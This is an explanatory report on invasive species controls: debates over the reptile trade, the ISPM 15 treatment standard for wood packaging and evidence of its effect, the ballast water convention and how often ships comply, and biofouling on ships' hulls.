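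### What the reptile trade objects to

Reptile breeders point out that they acquired their snakes legally. Under the government's reading of the Lacey Act, they could have faced a fine or six months in prison for sending one to a customer in the next state. USARK's *More on the Lawsuit* (2017) calls this "regulatory overreach", and the appeals court agreed that the law did not support the government's reading. More than 200 people called in when Florida's commissioners considered the 2021 rules (WUFT, 2021). The commissioners passed the rules unanimously, but allowed commercial breeding of tegus and green iguanas to continue until June 2024 so that businesses could adjust.

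Climate is a better argument against a national ban. The US Geological Survey estimated that the climate in roughly a third of the United States could suit Burmese pythons, but another group estimated a much smaller area. The Fish and Wildlife Service defended the larger estimate, arguing that the rival model used far too many climate variables and so excluded suitable places. However, when researchers moved pythons from the Everglades to outdoor enclosures in South Carolina, all the snakes died. A keeper in Minnesota is very unlikely to start a wild population there.

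This favours state rules, which can be strict in Florida and lenient in Minnesota. But state rules are harder to enforce. Imported snakes arrive mainly through a few ports, such as Miami and Los Angeles, whereas a buyer can drive a snake across a state line without passing an inspector.

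## Treating wood packaging before export

Beetle larvae in the pallet under a shipment of floor tiles usually arrive without the importer's knowledge, unlike a python or pond plant that someone buys deliberately. Pallets, crates and dunnage (loose timber that braces cargo) can accompany almost any goods, including steel and machinery that plant health officials would otherwise ignore. Most trading countries therefore require exporters to heat or fumigate the wood before it leaves.

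### Why the wood carries insects

Packaging makers mostly use cheap, raw timber. Thousands of insect species develop in bark or wood, and many attack dying or freshly cut trees. Their larvae usually take between several months and a few years to mature, so they can still be inside the wood after it has been sawn into boards, nailed into a crate and shipped to another continent. Bark beetles develop mainly under the bark, while longhorned beetles and other wood borers tunnel deeper.

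Some packaging probably comes from trees that insects have already killed. The Asian longhorned beetle and the emerald ash borer killed many planted poplars and ashes in China, especially in the 1990s. In *Wood borer detection rates on wood packaging materials entering the United States*, Haack, Hardin and colleagues (2022) suggest that manufacturers made packaging from some of the dead trees, which may be how both beetles reached the United States. They also cite an estimate that about 75% of containerised sea cargo entering the country in 2005–2007 included wood packaging.

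Inspectors easily miss a larva inside a board. The surface may show only a small hole or a little insect waste, and a 40-foot container can hold 44 pallets, many of them hidden by cargo. In March 2025, US inspectors at a rail yard in Port Huron, Michigan, noticed solid insect waste before finding live Asian longhorned beetle larvae inside pallets from Romania (Walsh, 2025, *Highly invasive wood-boring beetle intercepted at U.S. border*).

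Officials also struggle to work out where a pallet came from, because companies reuse and repair pallets for years. A normal risk analysis depends on knowing the origin of the wood, so IPPC members agreed on one set of treatments for all raw wood packaging.

### What ISPM 15 requires

The rules are in International Standard for Phytosanitary Measures No. 15 (ISPM 15), which the convention's members adopted in 2002. Under the current text, IPPC's *Regulation of wood packaging material in international trade* (2019), manufacturers must use debarked wood. Leftover pieces of bark may remain if they are less than 3 cm wide or smaller than 50 square centimetres. The wood must also go through one of four treatments:

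| Treatment | Code | Minimum requirement | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat chamber | HT | 56 °C for 30 continuous minutes throughout the wood, including the core | None on thickness |
| Microwaves or radio waves | DH | 60 °C for 1 continuous minute throughout the wood, including the surface | None on thickness |
| Methyl bromide gas | MB | 24 hours at 10 °C or above | No piece over 20 cm thick |
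| Sulphuryl fluoride gas | SF | 24 hours at 30 °C or above, or 48 hours at 20 °C or above | No piece over 20 cm thick, no very wet wood |

In a heat chamber, the 30-minute treatment starts only when the coldest part of the wood reaches 56 °C. Operators can check this with temperature sensors in the centre of the thickest pieces, or rely on the air temperature if earlier tests have established how long the core takes to heat up.

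The dose of a gas is its concentration multiplied by the exposure time. Methyl bromide at 21 °C or above requires 650 gram-hours per cubic metre, which is an average of about 27 grams per cubic metre for 24 hours. Colder wood needs up to 900 gram-hours per cubic metre. Methyl bromide damages the ozone layer, so the standard encourages countries to use the other treatments.

Treated packaging carries a stamp with the convention's symbol, a two-letter country code, the number of the producer or treatment company, and the treatment code. In the country where the wood is treated, a government body called the national plant protection organisation authorises companies to use the stamp and must at least audit them. Importing countries should accept the stamp without demanding a certificate or further treatment, although they can check the wood on arrival. Plywood, particle board and wood up to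 6 mm thick are exempt because they pose little risk.

An unaltered pallet never needs treating again, so the importing country often relies on a treatment that another government supervised years earlier. Anyone who replaces more than about a third of a pallet's parts must remove the old stamps and have the whole pallet treated again.

### How much infestation fell in the United States

The United States phased in the standard between September 2005 and July 2006. The best evidence of its effect comes from a US Department of Agriculture programme that inspects randomly chosen shipments and records clean shipments as well as infested ones.

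Haack, Britton and colleagues (2014), in *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15 on Reducing Wood Borer Infestation Rates*, used these records for October 2003 to September 2009. They found that the share of consignments with live borers or bark beetles fell by 36–52%, depending on the countries included and the date taken as the start of the rule. Of the four versions of the analysis, only the one with the 52% fall was statistically significant at even a lenient 10% threshold.

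The sample was too small to measure a modest fall reliably, but it had at least a 95% chance of detecting a 90% fall. The study is therefore good evidence that the standard did not achieve its original aim to "practically eliminate" the risk from most quarantine pests. In 2009 the convention's members changed the aim to significantly reducing the risk.

The 2022 study extended the earlier analysis to 2020 and added China. Inspectors found live borers or bark beetles in 180 of 87,571 consignments (0.21%). The last column shows how likely a fall at least as large as the one observed would be by chance if the true rate had not changed.

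| Period | Rule | Consignments inspected | Infested | Rate | Fall since 2003–04 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | Not yet in force | 3,549 | 12 | 0.34% | – | – |
| 2005–06 | Phased in | 9,869 | 13 | 0.13% | 61% | 1.7% |
| 2007–09 | In force, bark allowed | 17,125 | 31 | 0.18% | 47% | 5.4% |
| 2010–20 | In force, most bark banned | 57,028 | 124 | 0.22% | 36% | 10.2% |

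The improvement in the rate shrank as the standard became stricter, although Haack and colleagues had expected the rate to keep falling. The fall for 2010–20 just missed their 10% threshold.

The results also differed greatly between types of cargo and between countries. For general maritime cargo, which covers wood packaging with any goods that come by sea in containers, the rate barely changed, from 0.40% before the rule to 0.37% in 2010–20. The rate fell by 85% for Mexico, from 0.29% to 0.04%, and by 68% for Italy, from 0.72% to 0.23%. For Costa Rica, it rose from 0.07% in 2003–09 to 0.67% in 2010–20.

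The rate for China fell from 1.26% to 0.73%, but the change was not statistically significant because the earlier figure is based on only two infested consignments out of 159. The United States had already required treatment of Chinese packaging since 1998, so the comparison does not show what happened when China began treating its wood.

The main weakness of both studies is that they have little data from before the rule. The programme began checking wood packaging in October 2003, so "2003–04" covers only 15 months. If inspectors had found 8 infested consignments in that time instead of 12, the rate would have been 0.23% and would barely have fallen afterwards, while a few more detections would have made the standard look much more effective.

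Some exporters had probably also started treating their wood early, since New Zealand, Australia and the European Union adopted the standard before the United States. If so, the studies underestimate the standard's effect. Both cite a survey in New Zealand in 1989–91 that found live insects in 4.3% of consignments, and the recent American rates are at least 95% lower than that. But the 4.3% figure may be unusually high. The 2014 study also lists a 1993 survey in New Zealand that found 0.67% and one of Australian container cargo in 1997–99 that found 0.38%. The surveys used different methods, but they suggest that much of any fall came before ISPM 15 existed.

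### Why more infested wood may be arriving anyway

According to Haack and colleagues, the number of containers entering the United States grew by 68% between 2003 and 2020. If the infestation rate was 36% lower, the number of infested arrivals changed by a factor of

0.64 × 1.68 ≈ 1.08

By this calculation, infested arrivals rose by about 8% after the treatment rule took effect. They would have risen by 68% if the infestation rate had not fallen, so the treatment may have offset most of the growth in trade. The rate would have had to fall by about 40% to keep the number of infested arrivals steady. For general maritime cargo alone, where the rate fell by only 8%, the same calculation gives an increase of about 54%.

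This calculation assumes that wood packaging use grew as fast as container traffic, but some shippers may have switched to plastic or plywood. If wood packaging use grew by only 34%, half the growth in container traffic, infested arrivals would have fallen by about 14%. The calculation also compares container traffic in 2020 alone with an infestation rate averaged over 11 years.

Even a low rate means many infested shipments. The 2014 study estimated that 13 million containers with wood packaging entered the country in 2013. At a rate of 0.1%, 13,000 of them would have carried live wood pests, and at the later rate of 0.22%, nearly 29,000 would have. The true numbers are probably higher, because inspectors miss some insects.

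However, the risk may have fallen much more than the number of infested shipments, because the programme counts a consignment with one live larva the same as one with a thousand. Haack and colleagues cite a worst-case estimate of 38 emerald ash borer larvae in a pallet, or 1,672 in a full container. If only one pallet were infested and treatment had killed 95% of its larvae, about two would remain. If each larva had a one-in-a-thousand chance of founding a population, the establishment formula would give an 81% chance of an invasion from the full container and about 0.2% from the treated pallet. Nobody knows how often treatment makes this kind of difference, because inspectors don't record how many insects or infested pieces they find.

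### Why stamped wood still contains live insects

For 2006 onwards, the 2022 study counted only stamped wood. The shortage of early data makes the size of the fall uncertain, but it cannot explain why live insects are still found in supposedly treated wood.

Some pests in wood packaging probably survive proper heat treatment. The heat requirement in ISPM 15, the international standard for wood packaging, was originally meant for the pinewood nematode, a microscopic worm that kills pines, and the standard's drafters knew that some pests tolerate more heat. Recent tests at 56 °C for 30 minutes killed every emerald ash borer, but in a 2022 experiment by Robert Haack and Toby Petrice, some other borers survived in both hardwood and conifer logs. More borers died when the air in the chamber was hotter, but ISPM 15 sets no minimum air temperature. The US Forest Service's *Heat Treatment Kills Most,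 but Not All, Wood Borers in Wood Packaging Material* concludes that treated packaging may still pose some risk.

Other specialists blame how companies carry out the treatment. A chamber may have cold spots, workers may stack the wood too tightly for hot air to circulate, or a sensor may not reach the centre of a board. IFQRG's *Report of the 22nd Meeting of the International Forestry Quarantine Research Group* (2025) records that participants agreed 56 °C for 30 minutes works if all the wood receives it. It also notes continuing doubts in North America, where some have proposed 60 °C for 60 minutes instead.

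An insect that survives kiln treatment may have tolerated the heat or never received it, and survival alone doesn't show which. North American laboratories are therefore building water baths that heat insects to an exact temperature, so researchers can measure the lethal dose separately from the kiln's performance.

Fraud is harder to measure. A dishonest company can stamp untreated wood, and no reliable test can show whether a pallet has been heated. IUMI's *International Standard for Phytosanitary Measures (ISPM) 15 non-compliance* (2026), a paper by marine insurers, notes that the stamp is not difficult to forge. It describes 22 containers of machinery that US officials turned away from Houston after finding live insects in the packaging. The larvae's age showed that they had been in the wood before anyone built the crates, and the investigators concluded that nobody had treated it adequately.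 That holds only if proper treatment kills every larva, and the cause could have been either fraud or a badly run kiln. In the Port Huron case, officials thought the stamp was genuine but suspected that the heat treatment had gone wrong.

Insects can also move into wood after treatment, but this probably explains only a small share of the infestations. Most borers need bark to lay their eggs or feed their young larvae, though some ambrosia beetles can colonise bare wood. Inspectors recorded bark on only 15% of the infested consignments in 2010–20. Powderpost beetles and termites often attack dry wood after treatment, so the American studies excluded them.

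Poor or missing treatment probably accounts for more of the insects found in packaging than infestation after treatment does. The differences between countries seem to support this, since the same temperature should work equally well in Mexico and China, but the insects also differ. Inspectors found mostly bark beetles in Mexican packaging and mostly longhorned beetles in Chinese packaging. Debarking removes the habitat of bark beetles, and heat treatment warms insects near the surface more than those in the core, so the standard may work better against the pests in Mexican packaging.

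### Enforcement and new treatments since 2025

The required treatments have not changed since 2018, but the United States has become stricter about the stamp. The standard requires a hyphen between the country code and the company's number. According to CBP's *Stakeholder Reminder*, a notice from US customs, officials took no action over missing hyphens from March to December 2025 but resumed enforcement on 1 January 2026, partly to prevent fraudulent stamps. Because a hyphen is as easy to copy as the rest of the stamp, the rule will mainly catch careless forgers and honest companies that make mistakes.

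Other countries reported non-compliant German wood packaging 135 times between 2023 and September 2025, according to figures obtained by IUMI. Of these reports, 111 (82%) concerned marking or documents and 24 (18%) concerned pests. The figures may understate the pest problem, because larvae are harder for inspectors to spot than faulty stamps.

Britain recorded 99 interceptions of non-compliant wood packaging and other material in the year to March 2025, according to the Forestry Commission's *Interceptions of non-compliant solid wood packaging and other material*. Officials had 84% destroyed and the rest sent back. Without the number of inspections, these figures can't show whether compliance is improving.

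Researchers are looking for a replacement for methyl bromide. By 2025 nine countries had registered the gas ethanedinitrile for treating wood, although ISPM 15 does not yet include it. At the IFQRG meeting, a researcher from its manufacturer reported that it worked about as well as methyl bromide against a wood-boring wasp in commercial-scale tests, but neither gas appeared to kill every insect. A review of phosphine, which some exporters already use on wood, found that it generally fell short of quarantine standards and did not work against nematodes or fungi.

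Penalties could encourage companies to treat wood properly. In the United States, a fraudulent stamp can bring a civil fine of up to $100,000 or a criminal conviction. But the cost of a rejected shipment often falls on businesses that had no say in the packaging. IUMI describes a case in which Canadian officials detained a container shared by several unrelated shippers because the dunnage was infested, even though its stamp looked valid. All the shippers' goods were held up, although most of the shippers had no connection with the wood's supplier.

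## Treating ships' ballast water

A cargo ship that has just unloaded floats high in the water, where it is less stable and its propeller may not be fully submerged. The crew replaces the missing weight by pumping harbour water into ballast tanks, and pumps it out at a port where the ship takes on new cargo. Bacteria, algae, small crustaceans and the larvae of fish and mussels travel in the water, and mud collects at the bottom of the tanks.

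The zebra mussel reached North America in ballast water. Adult mussels attach to hard surfaces, but their larvae drift in the water for weeks, long enough for a ship to carry them across the Atlantic. In The Conversation, the biologist Anthony Ricciardi describes how a cargo ship from eastern Europe took on fresh water containing larvae in the mid-1980s and discharged some of it at a port on the Great Lakes. The mussels have since spread through much of the continent, where they clog water intakes and smother native mussels.

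Officials cannot check a ballast tank for every species, so they require a treatment meant to work against all of them. Organisms on the outside of the hull need separate rules.

### The Ballast Water Management Convention

Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in February 2004. It would take effect one year after 30 countries with at least 35% of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it. Ratifications reached that threshold in September 2016, so the Convention came into force on 8 September 2017.

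Ships built from then on had to meet the Convention's treatment standard from the start. According to the Australian Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Ballast water*, older ships had to comply at their first renewal survey on or after 8 September 2019. Renewal surveys are full inspections that normally take place every five years, so the last ships had until September 2024, more than 20 years after the IMO adopted the Convention.

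In the meantime, older ships could use mid-ocean exchange, known as D-1 after the regulation that defines it. The crew replaces harbour water with ocean water, if possible at least 200 nautical miles from land and in water at least 200 metres deep. Coastal organisms pumped out there are unlikely to survive, as are ocean organisms later released in a harbour.

D-1 requires a ship to replace at least 95% of its ballast water. A crew can empty and refill each tank, or pump in three times the tank's volume and let the excess overflow. If the incoming water mixes perfectly, the share of harbour water left after three volumes is e^−3, or about 5%. In practice, beams and corners inside the tank trap some water and mud.

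Exchange works best for ships sailing between freshwater ports, because the seawater also kills many of the organisms left in the tank. Those organisms may survive on voyages between saltwater ports. Many coastal voyages never go far enough from land for an exchange, and exchanging water in heavy seas can be unsafe.

The D-2 standard instead limits the number of viable organisms, meaning those that can still reproduce, in the water a ship discharges.

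| Organisms | D-2 limit |
|---|---|
| At least 50 micrometres across at the narrowest, mostly small animals | Fewer than 10 per cubic metre |
| From 10 to just under 50 micrometres, mostly algae | Fewer than 10 per millilitre |
| Cholera bacteria (toxic strains) | Fewer than 1 colony-forming unit per 100 millilitres, or per gram of small animals |
| *E. coli* | Fewer than 250 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |
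| Intestinal enterococci | Fewer than 100 colony-forming units per 100 millilitres |

A colony-forming unit is a cell or clump of cells that grows into a visible colony in a laboratory dish. The last two kinds of bacteria indicate sewage.

Water that meets the standard can still contain many living organisms. A large ship that discharges 10,000 cubic metres at the limit may release about 100,000 of the larger organisms and 100 billion of the smaller ones, because the limit for the smaller ones is set per millilitre rather than per cubic metre. Each total is spread across many species, so each species arrives in smaller numbers.

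### How ships treat the water

Most treatment systems have two stages. As the water comes aboard, a filter, often with a mesh of 40 or 50 micrometres, catches the larger animals and much of the mud, and the system flushes them back into the harbour. The second stage treats whatever passes through the filter.

In an ultraviolet system, water flows past lamps whose light damages organisms' DNA so that they cannot reproduce, but muddy water blocks the light. Crews usually run the water past the lamps again on discharge, because survivors can multiply during the voyage.

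Other systems use chlorine, which many of them make on board by passing an electric current through salt water. The chlorine keeps killing organisms in the tank for some time, and the crew neutralises any remaining chlorine before discharging the water. Making chlorine this way requires salt, so a ship in a river port may have to carry a supply of seawater. Dissolved plant matter uses up the chlorine, and the reactions can create toxic by-products.

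*Ballast Water Management 2025 Industry Survey Results*, a report by the international shipowners' association BIMCO, covers 3,231 ships. Ultraviolet systems were the most common, at about 30% of installations, and about 2% of ships used ozone.

The United States has not joined the Convention. Its Coast Guard has its own rules, with very similar numerical limits, but counts organisms differently. Under the Convention, an alga that is alive but permanently unable to reproduce does not count towards the limit. The Coast Guard refused to accept this, according to MarineLink, so makers of ultraviolet systems must meet two standards to sell them worldwide. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued new national discharge standards in 2024, but they take effect only once the Coast Guard has written rules to enforce them.

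### Fewer new species in the Great Lakes

The best evidence that ballast rules can prevent invasions comes from the Great Lakes, where authorities relied on seawater and inspections instead of D-2 treatment. Ocean-going ships reach the lakes through the modern St Lawrence Seaway, which opened in 1959. From then until 2006, a newly established alien species was discovered in the lakes every six to seven months on average. Ballast water had brought nearly two-thirds of them.

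In 1993 Canada and the United States began requiring ships to exchange freshwater ballast for seawater before entering the Great Lakes. Ships that declared no ballast on board were exempt, and they made up most of the traffic. Their tanks still held an average of 47 tonnes of water and 15 tonnes of sediment, along with living freshwater invertebrates. After unloading cargo at one lake port, these ships took on lake water, which mixed with the leftover water and sediment, and discharged the mixture at the next port.

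Canada closed this gap in 2006 and the United States in 2008. Ships now had to flush such tanks with ocean water until the salinity reached at least 30 parts per thousand, close to that of the open sea, and officials inspected every ship. Ricciardi and MacIsaac (2022), in *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion*, compared the number of new species discovered in three periods of 13 years:

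| Period | Ballast rule | New species found | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | None for most of the period | 19 | 1.5 |
| 1994–2006 | Exchange, with "empty" ships exempt | 26 | 2.0 |
| 2007–2019 | Flushing as well, every ship inspected | 4 | 0.3 |

The number fell by 85% between the second period and the third. Luck is a very poor explanation for this drop, because if species had kept turning up independently at the 1981–1993 rate, the chance of finding four or fewer in 13 years would have been about 1 in 26,000.

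Ricciardi and his colleague Hugh MacIsaac tested whether changes in water temperature, ship traffic or search effort could explain the fall, and found that none could. Samples from ships' tanks also showed that flushing greatly reduced the number and variety of organisms inside. Sampling tanks is valuable because it tests the rule's effect on arrivals directly, without waiting for anyone to notice an invasion.

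The delay between a species' arrival and its discovery could also explain the fall, since some species that arrived after 2006 may still be undiscovered. Ricciardi does not discuss this delay in his article in The Conversation. But a constant delay cannot produce a fall by itself, because discoveries would follow arrivals at the same rate some years later. The delay would have had to become longer, and the check on search effort makes that less likely.

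The delay between a species' arrival and its discovery makes it harder to tell which rule reduced invasions. Suppose that two species a year were arriving before 2006 and that people took five years on average to find each one. About ten undiscovered species would then have been present when flushing began. If each had the same chance of discovery every year, people would have found about nine of them by 2019, even if nothing else had arrived. But they found only four species in total. Either people were discovering new species within about two years on average, or arrivals had begun to fall before 2006, perhaps because the 1993 rule had worked better than it seemed to. The living animals in the "empty" tanks suggest that flushing reduced arrivals more than the 1993 rule did.

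Flushing may not explain the whole fall. Ballast water has brought an average of 65% of the species found since 1959. If it brought the same share of the 26 found in the second period, stopping every arrival in ballast would have reduced the number to about nine, but it fell to four. The difference could be luck, though a number that low would occur by chance about 5% of the time, or ballast may have brought more than its usual share in those years. Ricciardi accepts that public education and laws against selling or keeping certain species may have helped too. The supply of species able to make the journey may also have been running low, but that should have caused a gradual decline, and the number of discoveries had just risen from 19 to 26.

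This success is little evidence of how well D-2 works, because the standard was only beginning to apply when the study period ended. The Great Lakes are also unusually well suited to flushing, because seawater kills many freshwater organisms, every ocean-going ship enters by the same route, and inspectors can measure a tank's salinity in minutes.

### How often treated water exceeds the limit

Checking a ship against D-2 takes much more work. Someone has to filter the water, often a cubic metre or more, and count the living animals under a microscope before they die. In 2022 Sarah Bailey, a Canadian government scientist, and colleagues published the results of such tests on 29 ships with treatment systems. Water from 14 of them (48%) exceeded the limit for larger organisms.

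Riviera's *High non compliance rates found in ballast water treatment in Australian ports* describes a similar study of 39 ships between 2021 and 2023, in which 16 of 44 samples (36%) failed. Both studies are small, and a true failure rate from about a third to a half would be consistent with both.

Outinen, Bailey and colleagues (2024) compiled the largest set of results in *Biological testing of ships’ ballast water indicates challenges*, which covers samples of treated water from 228 ships between 2017 and 2023. Nearly all the ships met the limits for smaller organisms and bacteria, but almost half of the samples exceeded the limit for larger organisms. Compliance did not improve significantly over the seven years. The data may include some ships from the earlier studies, so the three results are not necessarily independent.

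Some ships near the limit pass or fail by chance. If the water in a tank averages 8 larger organisms per cubic metre, a one-cubic-metre sample has a 28% chance of containing 10 or more. If it averages 12, the sample has a 24% chance of containing fewer than 10. These errors roughly cancel out, and they cannot explain why some ships exceeded the limit by hundreds or thousands of organisms.

After a May 2024 workshop in Nova Scotia, *Implementation of the Ballast Water Management Convention* by Bailey, Henein and colleagues still put compliance for larger organisms at about 50%.

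Bailey's 2022 study also offers a defence of treatment, which is that it appears to make high-risk discharges less common, even if many ships fail the standard. The establishment formula shows why this matters. Suppose, to keep the example simple, that all the larger organisms in a discharge of 10,000 cubic metres belong to one species, and that each has a one-in-ten-million chance of founding a population:

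| Organisms per cubic metre | Organisms discharged | Chance of establishment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the D-2 limit) | 100,000 | 1% |
| 20 | 200,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | Over 99.99% |

A ship that discharges water with 20 organisms per cubic metre fails the standard, but it is far less dangerous than one that discharges untreated water with 1,000. Treatment may therefore achieve more than half of what it should even if only 50% of ships pass.

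A few badly failing treatment systems can account for most of the organisms released. If 95 ships discharge water at the limit and five discharge the same volume with 5,000 organisms per cubic metre, those five release 96% of the organisms. Finding and repairing the few systems that barely work would therefore reduce the number released much more than bringing slightly faulty ones under the limit.

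### Why approval tests did not predict the failures

Every model of treatment equipment needs type approval, which a government grants based on tests on land and aboard a ship. Specialists run these tests on new equipment, with water that meets set conditions. Since June 2022, each newly installed system has also had to pass a commissioning test. Outinen and colleagues found that ships passed commissioning tests more often than later compliance tests, and they recommend retesting ships after commissioning to make sure the systems still work.

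A commissioning test takes place when the filter is new and the installers are probably still on hand. Later, the filter may tear or clog, a sensor may fail, or a new crew may not know the system. Treated water can also pick up organisms from mud or untreated water left in the tanks. Outinen and colleagues found no single feature of a ship or system that clearly determined whether it passed. The type of system, the filter mesh and the source of the water each affected compliance in only one of the two kinds of sample, either those from the tank or those from the discharge pipe.

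IMO members are considering stricter type-approval tests that would use more difficult test water and add an endurance test. IMO's *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session* summarises objections to the proposal. Global TestNet, a group of testing organisations, argued that facilities could not reliably achieve the proposed concentrations of organisms in the test water. BEMA, which represents equipment makers, objected to the broad scope of the changes.

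Port inspections have revealed little of the problem because officials mostly check documents and equipment. Australia told the IMO that its administrative inspection results did not match what scientists found in the water. In August 2025 its government issued advice to ships after an increase in violations involving treatment systems, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *Publication of Ballast Water Fact Sheet #1* (2025).

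From September to November 2025, port authorities in Europe, the North Atlantic and the Asia-Pacific region ran an inspection campaign on ballast water. They concentrated on certificates, records, equipment and the crew's knowledge, so the campaign could not show how many ships met the D-2 standard. It exposed confusion about how late owners could install systems approved under older guidelines. The IMO resolved this in spring 2026 by agreeing that systems approved under its 2016 guidelines may stay in use.

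Shipowners also currently face little risk of a penalty if their ship fails a test. When the Convention came into force, governments agreed on an "experience-building phase", during which they do not penalise a ship merely for exceeding the D-2 limit if it has an approved system that the crew has maintained and operated properly. This is understandable because well-run equipment can fail, but it gives owners less reason to find out whether their system works. By contrast, crews entering the Great Lakes knew that someone would check their tanks.

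### What shipowners say about the equipment

Shipowners say they have installed the equipment but often cannot make it work. BIMCO's survey, which began in February 2025, received usable answers from 37 companies, and 97% of their ships had an approved system. Companies described sensor faults, clogged filters, automatic shutdowns and so many alarms at once that crews could not tell which mattered. The problems tended to arise in port, when the same officers were also loading cargo or manoeuvring the ship. Some repairs took more than two months because engineers or spare parts were unavailable.

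Muddy water routinely caused problems in many ports and rivers, especially for ultraviolet systems. If the system shuts down while the ship is loading or unloading, the crew may bypass it and take on untreated water to keep working. Training was also uneven, as 32% of the companies relied entirely on what crews learned on board. But BIMCO concludes that better training would not be enough, because companies considered the complexity of the equipment and the condition of the water more important.

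The survey was voluntary, and shipowners benefit if regulators blame the equipment instead of the crew. BIMCO did not try to measure how many ships complied. But the complaint is credible, because the scientists, regulators and industry specialists at the Nova Scotia workshop also reported that some equipment could not operate in muddy water and was hard for crews to maintain.

The dispute is now mostly about what a ship should do after its treatment system fails. Interim IMO guidance from 2024 covers bypassing the system when water is difficult to treat and decontaminating the tanks afterwards. The International Chamber of Shipping, another shipowners' association, calls this guidance hard to follow in an article that TheSeaNation republished as *ICS Driving Practical Ballast Water Outcomes for Global Shipping*. China wants technical standards for port facilities that could treat ballast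 water when a ship's own system has failed. The chamber and its allies want the IMO to make clear that ports cannot force ships with their own systems to use such facilities.

### The 2026 amendments

In 2023 the IMO began a review of the Convention that it expected to take three years (IMCA, *IMO continues work on the Ballast Water Management Convention at MEPC 80*, 2023). The IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the resulting amendments at a session from 27 April to 1 May 2026. Approval settles the draft text, but the committee must adopt the amendments at a later session before they can take effect.

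*IMO MEPC 84*, a summary by DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, describes the main changes. Surveyors would have to test the organisms in a ship's ballast water at intermediate and renewal surveys, normally about twice every five years. They would also check that the crew had maintained the system and, on ships that use treatment chemicals, take samples every year to test for leftover chemicals. Discharging more of a chemical than the system's approval allows would become a breach of D-2. The amendments also strengthen the rules on reporting breakdowns promptly and repairing them by an agreed date.

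Biological tests at surveys would address the largest gap in the present system, since a ship can now go years after commissioning without anyone counting the organisms in its water. But owners know roughly when a survey is due and can have the filter cleaned and the sensors repaired beforehand. The Nova Scotia workshop recommended random tests as well as periodic ones. Random tests would better show how systems perform on ordinary voyages.

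The committee was due to adopt the amendments at its session from 30 November to 4 December 2026, but it is not yet clear whether it did. Early reports, including *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) and *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), focus on the committee's failure to agree on greenhouse gas rules.

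The new type-approval rules were also unfinished in spring 2026, and the experience-building phase ends only when both sets of amendments are in force. DNV expects the amendments to the Convention to take effect in spring 2028, and the International Chamber of Shipping expects the phase to end that autumn. Once the phase ends, ships that fail D-2 could face penalties.

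## Keeping ships' hulls clean

Even if every ballast treatment system worked, ships would still carry alien species on the outside of the hull. Biofouling is the growth of living things on underwater surfaces. On a bare hull, bacteria and microscopic algae form a film of slime within days. The larvae of barnacles, tubeworms, mussels and sea squirts then settle and grow, and small crabs and worms move into the gaps between them.

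Many of the animals in a ballast tank are drifting larvae, whereas a hull can carry adults that are ready to breed. A clump of mussels on a hull already has mates close together, and may release millions of eggs if it spawns in a harbour.

### Where the growth builds up

Larvae settle most easily in still water, so a ship that waits at anchor for weeks fouls much faster than one that keeps moving. Fast flow past the hull also helps wash off slime and young animals, and many coatings need that flow to work properly. Coatings wear out with age, and fenders, tugs, anchor chains and the seabed can scrape them off, leaving unprotected patches where organisms can settle.

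The worst growth is often in niche areas, the recesses and fittings that the flow of water hardly reaches. One example is the sea chest, a recess behind a grating through which the ship draws in water for cooling and ballast. Another is the thruster tunnel, which runs across the hull and holds a propeller that pushes the ship sideways. The *Situation report* from New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries (MPI) describes a ship so fouled, most heavily in its niche areas, that officials sent it straight to dry dock.

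### How many invasions begin on a hull

Estimates of the share of marine invasions that began on hulls are high but uncertain. In 2010 the marine biologists Chad Hewitt and Marnie Campbell estimated that 55% to 69% of the alien species established in coastal waters and estuaries worldwide had arrived this way. They relied largely on each species' biology to judge which vectors could have carried it. Biosecurity New Zealand's *Cruise ships cleaner over the past summer season* puts the figure for New Zealand's marine pests at about 90%, but does not explain how the agency arrived at it.

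In a Norwegian study, researchers filtered a world register of introduced marine species and found 82 that were invasive and had probably travelled on hulls, according to Canada et al.'s *Development of a legally binding framework* (2024), a proposal by eight governments to the IMO. The true number is probably much higher, because the researchers left out brackish-water species and the register had no microorganisms.

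It is hard to tell whether a species arrived on a ship's hull or in its ballast water, because the same ship can carry organisms in both places and nobody sees them arrive. A mussel could have come as an adult on the hull or as a larva in a ballast tank. Sea chests add to the difficulty because they are part of the hull, but ballast water passes through them on its way to the tanks. An assessor can use a species' biology to show only that it could have arrived on a hull.

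If hulls bring 60% of the marine species that ships introduce, even perfect ballast water treatment would prevent at most 40% of those introductions. Species that can travel both in ballast water and on hulls would still arrive on hulls.

The success of ballast rules in the Great Lakes is therefore a poor guide to what they can achieve in seaports. Ships reach the lakes from the sea, and fresh water kills many of the marine animals on their hulls. Animals on a ship sailing between two seaports with similar temperatures face no such change.

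### Coatings, plans and inspections

Owners rely first on coatings. Some slowly wear away and keep exposing fresh biocide, a chemical that kills settling organisms. Others have a slippery silicone surface that animals struggle to grip. *Implementation of the 2023 Biofouling Guidelines by ships* (2025), a paper by the shipowners' associations ICS, BIMCO, INTERTANKO and INTERCARGO, reports that the best coatings last five years or longer. They last that long only if the shipyard applies them correctly and the ship keeps to the speeds and routes for which the owner chose them.

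Owners can fit niche areas with devices that release chemicals, pass an electric current or emit ultrasound. These devices may kill animals without removing them, and ultrasound may disturb marine wildlife.

A biofouling management plan sets out how the crew will protect each part of the hull, and a record book logs what they did. In a 2024 BIMCO survey, 77% of participants said they had such a plan and 74% said they regularly inspected the hull and niche areas. These answers do not show how clean the ships are, and owners who ignore biofouling may have been less likely to take part.

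Owners often decide when to inspect a hull by watching for lost speed or extra fuel use, but an engine fault has the same effect. These signs are also a poor way to find invasive species, since mussels inside a sea chest add very little drag. Finding them usually takes a diver or a remotely operated vehicle with a camera.

### Cleaning a hull without releasing what grows on it

Proactive cleaning removes slime before larger animals can grow. The equipment is still new and scarce, so most underwater cleaning is reactive. Divers use brushes or water jets to remove established growth, often while the ship is at anchor.

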